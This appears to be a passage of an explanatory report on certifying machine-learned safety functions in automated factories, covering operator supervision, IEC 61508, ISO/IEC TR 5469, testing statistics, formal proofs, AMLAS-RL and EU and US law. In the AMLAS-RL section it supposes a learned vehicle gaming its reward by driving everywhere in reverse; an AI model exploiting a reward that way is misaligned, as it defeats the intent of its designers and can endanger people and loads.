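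The responder ranks above the remote operator because the responder is the one who can get hurt. Turning a switch at the cell to local control should block every remote start. The responder may know less about the process than the operator and might stop a reactor without realising it needs cooling. That is another reason to build the safe sequence into the button instead of relying on the person who presses it.

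EU law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no danger, so a conveyor can resume when parts arrive. But a model should never decide to restart a robot after a light curtain or gate has stopped it. A remote operator must be able to confirm that the danger zone is empty, unless the control system prevents a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, the regulation accepts a warning signal that gives people time to leave or to prevent the start. The signal is weak protection for a technician who is wearing ear defenders or lying under a machine.

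A learned controller that lost its authority because it behaved badly should regain it in stages, not with one click. Eide and Holt would first let it propose actions that people confirm, then run it under full supervision and audit the cause of the failure. They would also apply restrictions automatically but require human review before extending what the robot may do.

### How much one operator can supervise

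No public study appears to have measured how quickly remote operators take over machines in a lights-out factory, or how many machines one person can safely supervise. In laboratory experiments on attention that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for rare double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. A night operator watching camera images for something unusual has a similar task.

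Under the EU regulation, designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". In practice, an alarm should direct the operator to the right camera, so that noticing a problem does not depend on someone already watching that camera.

The operator then needs time to understand the situation and respond. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 20 to find the right image and work out the problem, and 5 to give a command. During those 35 seconds, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s covers 70 m, so the operator is too slow to protect against it. An oven warming by 2 °C a minute gains just over 1 °C in the same time, so the operator can respond adequately.

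The delay also depends on the number of machines. If each machine needs help once every four hours and each request takes eight minutes on average, 15 machines occupy half of the operator's time. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about eight minutes. With 24 machines, the operator is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is about 32 minutes. Adding 60% more machines can therefore quadruple the average wait, which a manager who looks only at the operator's idle time would not expect.

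### EU rules on lost links and supervision

For machinery in general, the EU regulation requires that the loss or return of power or the network connection not create a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or fail to carry out a stop command it has already received. A fixed machine may keep running when the link fails if it can do so safely without the control room. This matters for furnaces and reactors, which can be dangerous to stop suddenly.

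The rule is stricter for remote-controlled mobile machinery, which must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no confirming signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition is in effect a legal requirement for a watchdog, although the regulation lets the designer set the time limit.

Autonomous mobile machinery, such as a self-driving transport vehicle, must work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it commands. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state. A vehicle that needs a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. In a plant with such vehicles,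 a broken link to the control room could therefore halt all internal transport, including deliveries to machines that are still running.

The regulation allows the supervisor's actions only when the supervisor can see the vehicle's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this applies to stopping as well as starting, so a failed camera would disable the remote stop when the supervisor most needs it. The drafters were probably thinking of starting and moving the vehicle. A designer can avoid the problem by making the vehicle stop automatically when it loses the camera image or a protective device.

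### Automatic stops and human judgement

An automatic stop is often the better choice because it is faster. In the earlier example, the scanner stopped the vehicle in 1.2 m, compared with 5.6 m for an alert operator who was already watching. Automatic stops also work when the link to the control room has failed, and they do not depend on an operator staying alert through the night.

Human judgement is more useful when a danger develops slowly, when nobody foresaw it, or when the stop itself could do damage. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, a robotics researcher says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. He argues that robots with AI respond to many more kinds of input and need a more layered approach. This is a good reason to add protections, but not to replace a fast automatic stop with a slow human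 one.

The operator and the automatic safety system can share a decision if there is time. Suppose an oven is 10 °C below its limit, warms by 2 °C a minute and needs one minute to shut down safely. The operator then has up to four minutes to look for a cause or reduce the heat. If nobody acts by then, the oven shuts itself down. The vehicle has no time to wait for the operator, so it has to brake first and alert the operator afterwards.

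An operator may reasonably postpone a stop that protects only production, for example to let a lathe complete a nearly finished part. Allowing an operator to cancel a safety function is much harder to defend. At Andover, even staff on site wrongly turned off the sprinklers. A remote operator would have less information when deciding, and might later be blamed for the decision.

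## What evidence can support certification of a learned component

A certifier who rates an ordinary emergency stop can read its specification, trace its circuit and look up a failure rate for each part. A trained network has none of these in the usual form. If a network stops a robot when it recognises a person in a camera image, its designers cannot write a complete specification, because nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like in every posture, light and set of overalls. An engineer can inspect the network's millions of numerical weights but cannot follow them as a chain of reasons. The manufacturer cannot publish a failure rate for the network either, because its errors are systematic faults.

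If the network misses a person in an image, it will usually miss them again when given the same image. Its failure rate depends on how often such images occur, so the same network can fail more often in one factory than in another. Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that it is an open question how engineers can verify machine-learned parts of safety-critical systems.

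### What IEC 61508 allows

The current edition of the software part of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) predates the rise of modern deep learning. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog from Analog Devices, summarises the standard as marking AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and being neutral at SIL 1. A developer can still use AI above SIL 1, but has to justify the choice in the safety plan and agree it with the assessor. The entry is narrower than the summary suggests, since it concerns AI that corrects faults. Another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient support for supervision in "diverse channels of a system", where different technologies do the same job.

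A third edition is close but apparently still unpublished as of early December 2026. The final vote on IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. The new edition sorts software into technology classes. According to the draft scope published by the British standards body BSI, it covers class I, covers class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III. Hardware that runs class III software can still have a SIL, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer even though the model running on it has no SIL.

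The new edition of IEC 61508 will not settle how to test a learned model. In *Understanding IEC 61508* (Gofore, 2025), Anton Alexeev expects the topic to be ready at about the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

Other standards bodies have mostly dealt with AI outside safety functions. An ISO technical report (2021) covers machine learning in machinery but excludes safety-related sensors and other safety systems that use AI. The planned changes in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would add AI guidance for areas that are not safety-critical.

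### Usage levels and technology classes

The most detailed framework is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a certifier cannot certify compliance with it. Its usage levels describe how closely the AI is connected to safety. The factory examples in the table are illustrations.

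| Level | Role of the AI | Factory example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | A camera network that stops a robot when it recognises a person |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network that checks a safety sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | Helps only during development of a function that makes automated decisions | A language model that drafts a safety controller's stop program |
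| B2 | Helps only during development of a function that makes no automated decisions | A language model that drafts the controller's diagnostic display |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that sets valves, as at Yokkaichi |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Software on a separate network that sorts finished parts by colour |

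The technology class describes how well engineers can assess the AI. In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In class II, engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps in those standards. In class III, no adequate set of methods is known. One product can contain components from more than one class. The identical Indian edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), gives the example of a neural network whose C++ libraries belong to class I, while the deep-learning model more likely belongs to class II or III.

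The camera network is at level A1 and can be class II at best. The colour-sorting software is at level D, where any class is acceptable and the model may keep learning while it runs. At all other levels, learning has to finish before the model goes into use.

The valve controller is the least obvious case. A learned controller that runs close to a limit changes how often a safety system has to act, which is the report's own example of level C. An owner might expect level D because a separate safety controller protects the plant. If an assessor put the valve controller in class III, the report would offer no way to justify it, even though it performs no safety function.

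For class II, engineers choose the properties they need at three stages: collecting data, learning from them and producing outputs. They then select methods for each property and set acceptance criteria. Egawa and Mariani list criteria for single pixels, images, sequences of images and whole data sets. For example, a camera network that misses one image in a hundred may be acceptable if it almost never misses several in a row, but an average over single images would not show whether the misses were consecutive.

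TS 22440, the successor to the report, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft, whose technical content can change, when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the series keeps the scope of TR 5469 and includes general considerations on how security threats affect safety. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* adds that the examples are for use with existing functional safety standards.

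None of the three parts appears to have been published. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of class II software will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Without a failure rate for the weights, the obvious alternative is to run the model and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

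P = e^(−λT)

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

| Target for dangerous failures | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
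| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |

A single failure raises the requirement for SIL 3 to about 47 million hours, or 5,400 machine-years. If engineers correct the fault that caused it, they have a different model and the count should start again.

A fleet of a thousand cells running the same model day and night would reach 30 million hours in about three and a half years. But an hour in which nobody enters the cell hardly tests the camera network. If people enter each cell four times a month, those 30 million hours include about 164,000 entries, which provide nearly all the evidence. A test team could stage that many in about four months, at one a minute around the clock. Making the staged entries varied enough would be difficult, and the network may recognise every member of the team but still miss a technician kneeling behind a pallet.

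The cells in a fleet also resemble each other. If they all have the same lighting and camera position, a thousand cells may only repeat the same test. The owner also has to notice the failures. Where a light curtain stops the robot too, the plant will not discover that the network missed a person unless it compares the two signals. This comparison is one of the best uses of a fleet. The network can run for years without controlling the robot while the plant logs every entry that the curtain detected and the network missed.

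Drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508 add guidance on estimating failure rates, with confidence intervals, from equipment in use. They also revise the annex on components that are "proven in use".

Simulation is faster still. A thousand simulated cells running at 100 times real speed would complete 30 million hours in under two weeks. Egawa and Mariani recommend simulation for well-chosen stress tests that would take too long or cost too much in reality. Physical tests can then check the simulator, expose problems nobody thought of, and show effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop.

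Simulated hours cannot simply replace real ones, because the simulator may omit whatever makes the model fail. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that it omits a condition that would cause a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the limit for SIL 3, however long the simulation runs. The German heating controller performed worse on the real network than in simulation, which suggests that 1% would often be too low an estimate.

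### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a range instead of a sample. Suppose a very small network reads x, the number of degrees an oven is below its limit, and opens the heating valve by y percentage points:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2)

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 4 when x is between 0 and 10. A fast method calculates the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 8, so the method's upper bound on y is 10 − 0 = 10. The network is safe, but the proof fails because the method does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

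An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is below 2, the second term is zero and y equals x. If x is 2 or more, y equals x − (x − 2) = 2. The valve therefore never opens by more than 2 points, which proves the property.

Each max term acts as a switch, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them individually, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 switches each. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, usually to prove that slightly altering one particular picture does not change the answer. Robot policies often have billions of weights, and nobody appears to have proved a useful safety property for a complete one.

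Camera networks are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because engineers have no formula for "a person is in the picture", as they do for "the valve opens by no more than 4 points". A proof that small changes to one photograph of a technician do not alter the network's output does not cover other photographs. The valve proof is also limited. It covers a single step, so showing that the oven stays below its limit over time would also require a model of the oven. It also assumes that the thermometer is correct and that the computer's rounding errors do not matter. These gaps are manageable for a small process controller, where a proof can replace a large number of tests, but a proof about a camera network covers only a small part of what a certifier needs to know.

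### Building a safety case in stages

No single kind of evidence is sufficient, so developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A widely used method for building one is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021 for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. The paper demonstrates the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

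| Stage | What the team produces | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Reach the goal before the energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can build to | No change, because the model controls the whole vehicle |
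| 3. Data | Plans for training, internal testing and verification | Random positions for all objects, 500 training runs at first |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results | A network that turns 48 sensor readings into two wheel speeds |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Random trials, trials that start near the obstacle, and model checking |
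| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

The main change is in stage 3. In supervised learning, the team collects separate sets of examples for training and testing. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so the team has to plan how the learner will explore. The data must still be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, so a simulator must behave like the real vehicle and cover all the places the vehicle may go. The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the model, so they cannot tune the model to pass it.

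The reward rose as the vehicle approached the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

| Test | Reached the goal, % | Average time in unsafe zones, steps | Hit the obstacle, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 trials | 60.2 | 15.9 | 7.6 |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8 | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
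| Model checking | 60.4 | 17.5 | 5.8 |

The vehicle passed the random tests but missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised going back to stage 3. This is the strongest argument for the method, because a separate team looked for a difficult situation and found a weakness that did not show in the averages. Model checking also missed it, probably because the mathematical model was built from 5,000 ordinary trials.

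The test results are weak evidence for certification. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so even the internal test did not establish the required 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be chance, since 250 trials leave an uncertainty of about six percentage points either way. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the reported figure is an average, and an average of 15.9 steps can include many missions that take more than 20.

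As printed, the formulas for the model checker swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The published results make sense only with the codes the right way round, so the mistake is probably confined to the text, but it shows how a valid proof can establish the wrong property.

AMLAS-RL organises the evidence but does not produce a SIL. A factory vehicle that made 20 trips an hour and collided on 5.4% of them would have about one collision an hour. Imrie and colleagues chose the targets for a demonstration and plan to repeat the work with a physical robot. They also expect problems that the requirements do not cover. A vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would satisfy the reward but could endanger the load. The log in stage 6 therefore records sequences of behaviour as well as single errors.

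### When the model changes

All this evidence applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, and a model that improves on average may get worse in a rare situation it used to handle. The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that the behaviour of a continuously improved model gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

An update affects some evidence more than the rest.

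| Evidence | After an update |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | Still valid if the model's task and surroundings are the same |
| Test scenarios and checks of the simulator | Reusable, with new scenarios for whatever prompted the update |
| Test results and formal proofs | Apply only to the old weights, so the team has to repeat them |
| Failure-free operating hours | Start again from zero, unless someone can show that the change is irrelevant |

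Frequent updates make a long operating record almost impossible to build. A fleet of 1,000 machines that receives a new model every three months collects about 2.2 million hours with each version. Even without a failure, those hours can't support a claim below 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is too high for SIL 2. Similarly, the four years of operation at Yokkaichi count as one record only if the model stayed the same, and Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether it did.

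Developers can try to reuse evidence from an old version of a model by showing that the new version behaves the same way. If both versions give the same answer for a million independent recorded inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than three inputs in a million. For a model that decides once a second, three in a million is one disagreement every 93 hours. Comparing versions is a good way to catch a bad update, but it cannot show that a claim of one failure in ten million hours still holds for the new version.

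The draft third edition adds requirements for regression testing, according to IEC. In regression testing, engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. For a learned model, the test set should include every past failure and near miss.

If a vendor updates a model that runs on the vendor's own servers, the owner's evidence may no longer apply. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice of any change. If the model is installed locally, the plant can check its digital fingerprint at each startup and refuse to run unapproved weights. A new version can first run alongside the old one without controlling any machines.

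Refusing all updates also has a drawback, because raw materials, products and machines change while the model stays the same. If approving a new version takes six months, operators may spend that time running a model they know is outdated.

### Certifying the model or the protection around it

The alternative is to make no safety claim for the model and certify only the conventional protection. In the best case, established methods are enough. For example, they cover the whole chain of a light curtain, a safety controller and two contactors, all of which have published failure rates. The owner can retrain the model every week without recertifying the protection, provided that the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

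That condition can require much more reliable protection. The earlier calculation for the gas-fired oven assumed that its ordinary temperature control fails only once in ten years. A designer who assumes nothing about a learned controller has to suppose that its commands would always overheat the oven, so every dangerous failure of the protection leads to an accident. To keep accidents to one in 10,000 years, the protection may fail dangerously at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is near the strict end of SIL 3. With ordinary control and no operator, the same target required only the strict end of SIL 2. Fixed limits or a safety filter may reduce the number of demands on the protection, but the designer can take credit for them only with evidence that they are reliable.

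Conventional protection works only if a sensor can detect the danger. A thermometer can detect an overheating oven, but a light curtain cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, and no standard safety sensor recognises a cup of milk above a power strip. The case for certifying a model is strongest when only a model can recognise the hazard. A certified person detector might also let robots keep working while a technician repairs a machine at the other end of the hall, whereas a simpler system would stop everything.

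Where there is neither a conventional backup nor a known safe range of actions, a model that decides alone would need the full testing evidence, and EU law may require an outside body to assess it. Egawa and Mariani describe a possible design for this situation, in which several learned models do the same job and a voter compares their outputs. To limit common-cause failures, the models need different development teams, training data and sensors. Someone still has to measure how often they all fail together.

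The case for certifying a learned component is much stronger if the claim about its performance is modest. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one entry in ten, a tester needs 29 representative entries without a miss. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred takes 299. A detector with either miss rate could not protect a technician by itself. Behind a certified light curtain, it could reduce the remaining risk tenfold or more if the two fail independently. If the estimated miss rate were wrong, the curtain would still provide its own protection.

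The walking robot is harder to fit into either approach, because it relies on software to keep its balance while stopping, and nobody can yet certify that software. A plant could still avoid relying on the software by keeping the robot behind a locked gate, cutting its power before the gate opens, and accepting that it will sometimes fall over.

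## How certification law is adapting to learned safety functions

In some markets, a developer cannot sell a trained model as a safety device, however well tested, until an outside body accepts the evidence. The European Union has the most detailed new rules. Its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive written long before factories used trained models. Launer and Karrasch (2026), two lawyers who advise machine makers, note in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that there is no transition period. A machine that first goes on sale that day must meet the new rules even if its maker designed it years earlier.

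### Which products an outside body must check

Makers of most machines check their own products. They assess the risks, compile the technical documents and sign a declaration that the machine meets the law. The European Union's regulation has two lists of exceptions. Products on the stricter list, Part A, must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check whether products meet EU law. Products on Part B also need this assessment unless the maker fully follows harmonised standards written for that type of product. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has recognised, so a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

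Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a system built in, but for these machines the notified body examines only the learned system. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions, whether or not they use learning.

The maker of a Part A product can choose among three procedures. In the first, which suits a mass-produced camera, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the maker then ensures that later units match. In the second, the notified body approves the maker's entire quality system. In the third, which suits a one-off robot cell, the notified body examines one finished unit.

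When the European Commission proposed the law, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202*, 2021). The final text reflects this concern. A product that presents a serious risk belongs in Part A if, for example, no harmonised standard covers it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions currently apply to learned safety functions.

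### What the machine has to do

The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in ways the maker intends and can foresee at the time of sale. Suppose a transport vehicle keeps to the middle of the aisle at first but learns shorter routes from the traffic in a hall. Its maker can foresee that it will learn to cut corners, including the one beside the door where technicians enter, so the assessment must cover that corner. It does not have to cover changes that nobody could foresee, so protection against those depends on the other rules.

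A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is fairly easy to enforce, because a safety controller can monitor an arm's position and cut the power at the boundary. The task is harder to enforce, and a robot can stay within both limits and still endanger someone. For example, a robot that moves brackets from a bin to a tray may pass one over a kneeling technician. If a robot policy accepts any written instruction, its maker could also define the task so broadly that the rule excludes almost nothing.

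The regulation also bans changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them, and explicitly includes the learning phase. In the earlier light-curtain example, a robot that stopped in 0.5 seconds needed a curtain at least 928 mm away. If the robot learns to move faster and its stopping time rises to 0.6 seconds, the required distance becomes 1,600 × 0.6 + 128 = 1,088 mm. A curtain still at 928 mm would be 160 mm too close, so the control system has to block the faster setting, even if it would raise output.

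The regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe, but it does not define what counts as a correction. Since engineers cannot pick out the weights that make a network overlook kneeling people, the practical options are to restore an earlier version, tighten the fixed limits around the model or switch it off. In a lights-out factory, the remote operator needs at least one of these options ready at any hour. Retraining takes longer and produces a model that the notified body has not examined.

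The rules on task, movement space and correction apply only to self-evolving systems. They cover the ordinary control system as well as the safety functions, so they can apply to a robot policy with no safety role. The ban on hazardous settings and the rules on stopping apply to every machine. The regulation also requires logging.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

Most industrial models learn during development and then run with fixed weights. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so whether the term covers these models is disputed.

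*Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), by the testing company Intertek, argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from training and remains after training ends. On this reading, a pre-trained network that detects anomalies in a safety system is self-evolving even if its weights never change again. The lawyers Launer and Karrasch take the narrower view that a system is not covered once it is fully trained and no longer develops. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Intertek sells assessments and the lawyers' clients would have to pay for them.

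The wording mostly supports the narrow reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate criteria. If training alone made a model self-evolving, the second criterion would add almost nothing to the first. The risk-assessment rule also refers to evolution during the machine's life, and the ban on hazardous settings mentions the machine's own learning phase. The regulation's introduction describes newer machines that can learn to perform new actions, which also suggests learning in use (European Union, 2023).

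The law's purpose better supports the broad reading. A notified body is supposed to examine products whose risks the maker may be unable to assess alone, and freezing the weights does not make a network easier to understand. The exemption for ordinary software is also narrow. Gorenflos López (2025) quotes it in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a set of slides from the German machinery association VDMA, as covering software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its decisions. Gorenflos López notes that many gradations are possible between the two extremes.

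In one of these gradations, which will probably be common, a vendor collects images from its customers' plants and sends out a retrained detector every, say, three months. Each version is frozen, but the product's behaviour evolves over the years. The prefix "self-" suggests that this does not count, because people decide on every update, but "partially" could be read to include it.

The European Commission has not settled the question. It is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe the guide as purely supportive and non-binding, so even an agreed chapter would not bind a court. By 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU)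 2023/1230*. The group writing the guide had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The Commission could give a firmer answer by adding categories to Part A through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law unless Parliament or the member states object.

The table shows what appears to follow from each reading.

| Product | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
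| Person detector that keeps learning after sale | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body | Maker may self-assess if suitable harmonised standards cover everything; otherwise notified body |
| Frozen person detector, built into a robot cell and not sold separately | Notified body, for the detector only | Maker's own declaration |
| Learned valve controller with no safety function | Maker's own declaration | Maker's own declaration |

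The dispute currently makes little practical difference for a detector sold separately, because the detector is listed in Part B either way and its maker can avoid a notified body only by applying standards that cover all the relevant requirements. At the expert group's April 2026 meeting, participants were concerned that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements. The Commission was reviewing about 670 standards and planned to add restrictions where they fall short.

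The dispute matters much more for a detector that a robot maker builds into its own cell. Part B covers the detector as a separate product, but industrial robot cells are on neither list. On the narrow reading, a company could avoid outside assessment by building the same frozen network into its cell instead of buying it from a supplier, even though the technician's risk would be the same. This is a strong practical argument for the broad reading, though a court may prefer the narrow one.

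### Learned controllers outside the safety function

A learned controller that sets an oven's heating valve performs no safety function, so on either reading it may not need outside assessment before sale. The oven's maker still has to ensure that errors in the control logic do not create hazards.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, at first seems to close this gap. It defines a safety component partly by what happens if the component fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, the oven's valve controller could be a safety component too.

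However, an AI system in a machine is "high-risk" under the Act only if the product also needs third-party assessment. An industrial oven that is on neither machinery list does not need it, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to the oven's controller.

Removing workers can even take a machine off the lists. Part B covers metal presses and plastics-moulding machines only when people load or unload them by hand, so it excludes a press that a robot loads and unloads. That limit makes sense for the hazard the drafters had in mind, a worker's hand under the press. But a technician who clears a jam still reaches into the machine, and a learned controller may now set the machine's speed.

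There is a reasonable case for exempting such controllers from certification, because a separate safety controller should protect people whatever the model does, and a duty to certify every process model would discourage useful changes. The case is weaker if the model runs the process close to a limit and makes the safety controller act more often, as in the earlier oven example. Under the EU rules, the maker alone may be responsible for noticing this before sale.

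### Regulation 2026/1744

Under the original AI Act, a learned person detector would have had to meet the requirements of both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws connected to the Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few of its articles apply to products under Section B, where the product law has to supply the requirements.

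The Commission must therefore add the missing requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

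The AI Act still defines which systems are high-risk, so makers need it to find out whether these requirements will apply to them. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats products on both machinery lists as meeting the third-party assessment condition, even if the maker of a Part B product is allowed to check it without a third party. It also names a vision system that detects people in a robot cell as an example of a safety component. A frozen detector sold separately would then be high-risk under either reading of "self-evolving". The Commission published this draft before the new regulation took effect, so the final version may differ.

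Until harmonised standards for AI exist under machinery law, manufacturers can use those recognised under the AI Act. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This helps only if the AI Act standards are ready, and in September 2025 Gorenflos López expected most of them at least 12 months after their planned dates of July to December 2026.

Some factories will have to follow both arrangements. Pressure equipment stays in Section A, so a learned system that shuts down a reactor to prevent an explosion could fall directly under the AI Act, while one that stops a robot in the same factory falls under machinery law.

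### Are workers less protected in the meantime?

The objection on workers' behalf is that learned safety functions will be on sale for more than 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, before the detailed AI requirements apply. Equipment sold during that time will probably stay in use for many years. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace-risk policy in Europe, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing safety requirements apply throughout. But these requirements contain no detailed rules on matters such as training data quality.

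Most of this delay would have happened even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for products in that section from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Moving machinery to Section B does add a risk, because the requirements will no longer take effect automatically on that date. They now depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts on time, and Parliament or the member states can reject those acts.

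A second loss, which may be permanent, concerns the AI Act's duties for companies that use high-risk systems. According to Gorenflos López, these companies must have competent, trained staff supervise the system, monitor its operation, and inform employees before using it at their workplace. The list that the Commission must carry over omits these duties, and the Machinery Regulation applies mainly to makers and sellers. EU employers still have general duties to assess risks and inform workers, but a technician who enters a lights-out cell may lose a specific right to know that stopping the robot depends on a trained model.

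Industry replies that two overlapping laws made companies assess the same product twice. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of the learned component under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law. A single assessment could also improve safety, because the same assessor would examine the network, the brakes and the distance to the fence together.

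The saving is probably smaller than this suggests. Launer and Karrasch note that the original AI Act already allowed a single set of technical documents and followed the machinery assessment procedures. Industry has a good argument for one assessment, but that argument does not justify dropping the duties of companies that use the systems, because those duties never required a second assessment of the product.

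### The United States

The United States has no general system for approving industrial machinery before sale. OSHA mainly regulates employers. The general duty clause of the 1970 law that created OSHA requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. More specific OSHA rules require guards or other protection on machines, and lockout during servicing. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots.

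Under OSHA's lockout rule, a technician who repairs a robot generally has to lock it out, however well a learned model detects people. The rule requires a device that physically isolates the energy, and OSHA does not accept control-circuit devices such as push buttons. The rule exempts some minor, routine work during production if other measures protect the worker.

The technical detail comes from voluntary standards. In 2025 ISO updated both parts of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete robot applications and cells. The new editions set out functional safety requirements more explicitly, add cybersecurity, and incorporate previously separate guidance on people and robots working together. The Association for Advancing Automation, the American robot industry's trade body, adopted the two parts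 as the national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

R15.06 is voluntary, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised and a remedy is feasible. Customers and insurers may also require compliance with R15.06 in contracts. The standard does not solve the problem of rating a trained network, and an integrator who uses one for a safety function still has to show the required performance level under ISO 13849-1 or an equivalent standard.

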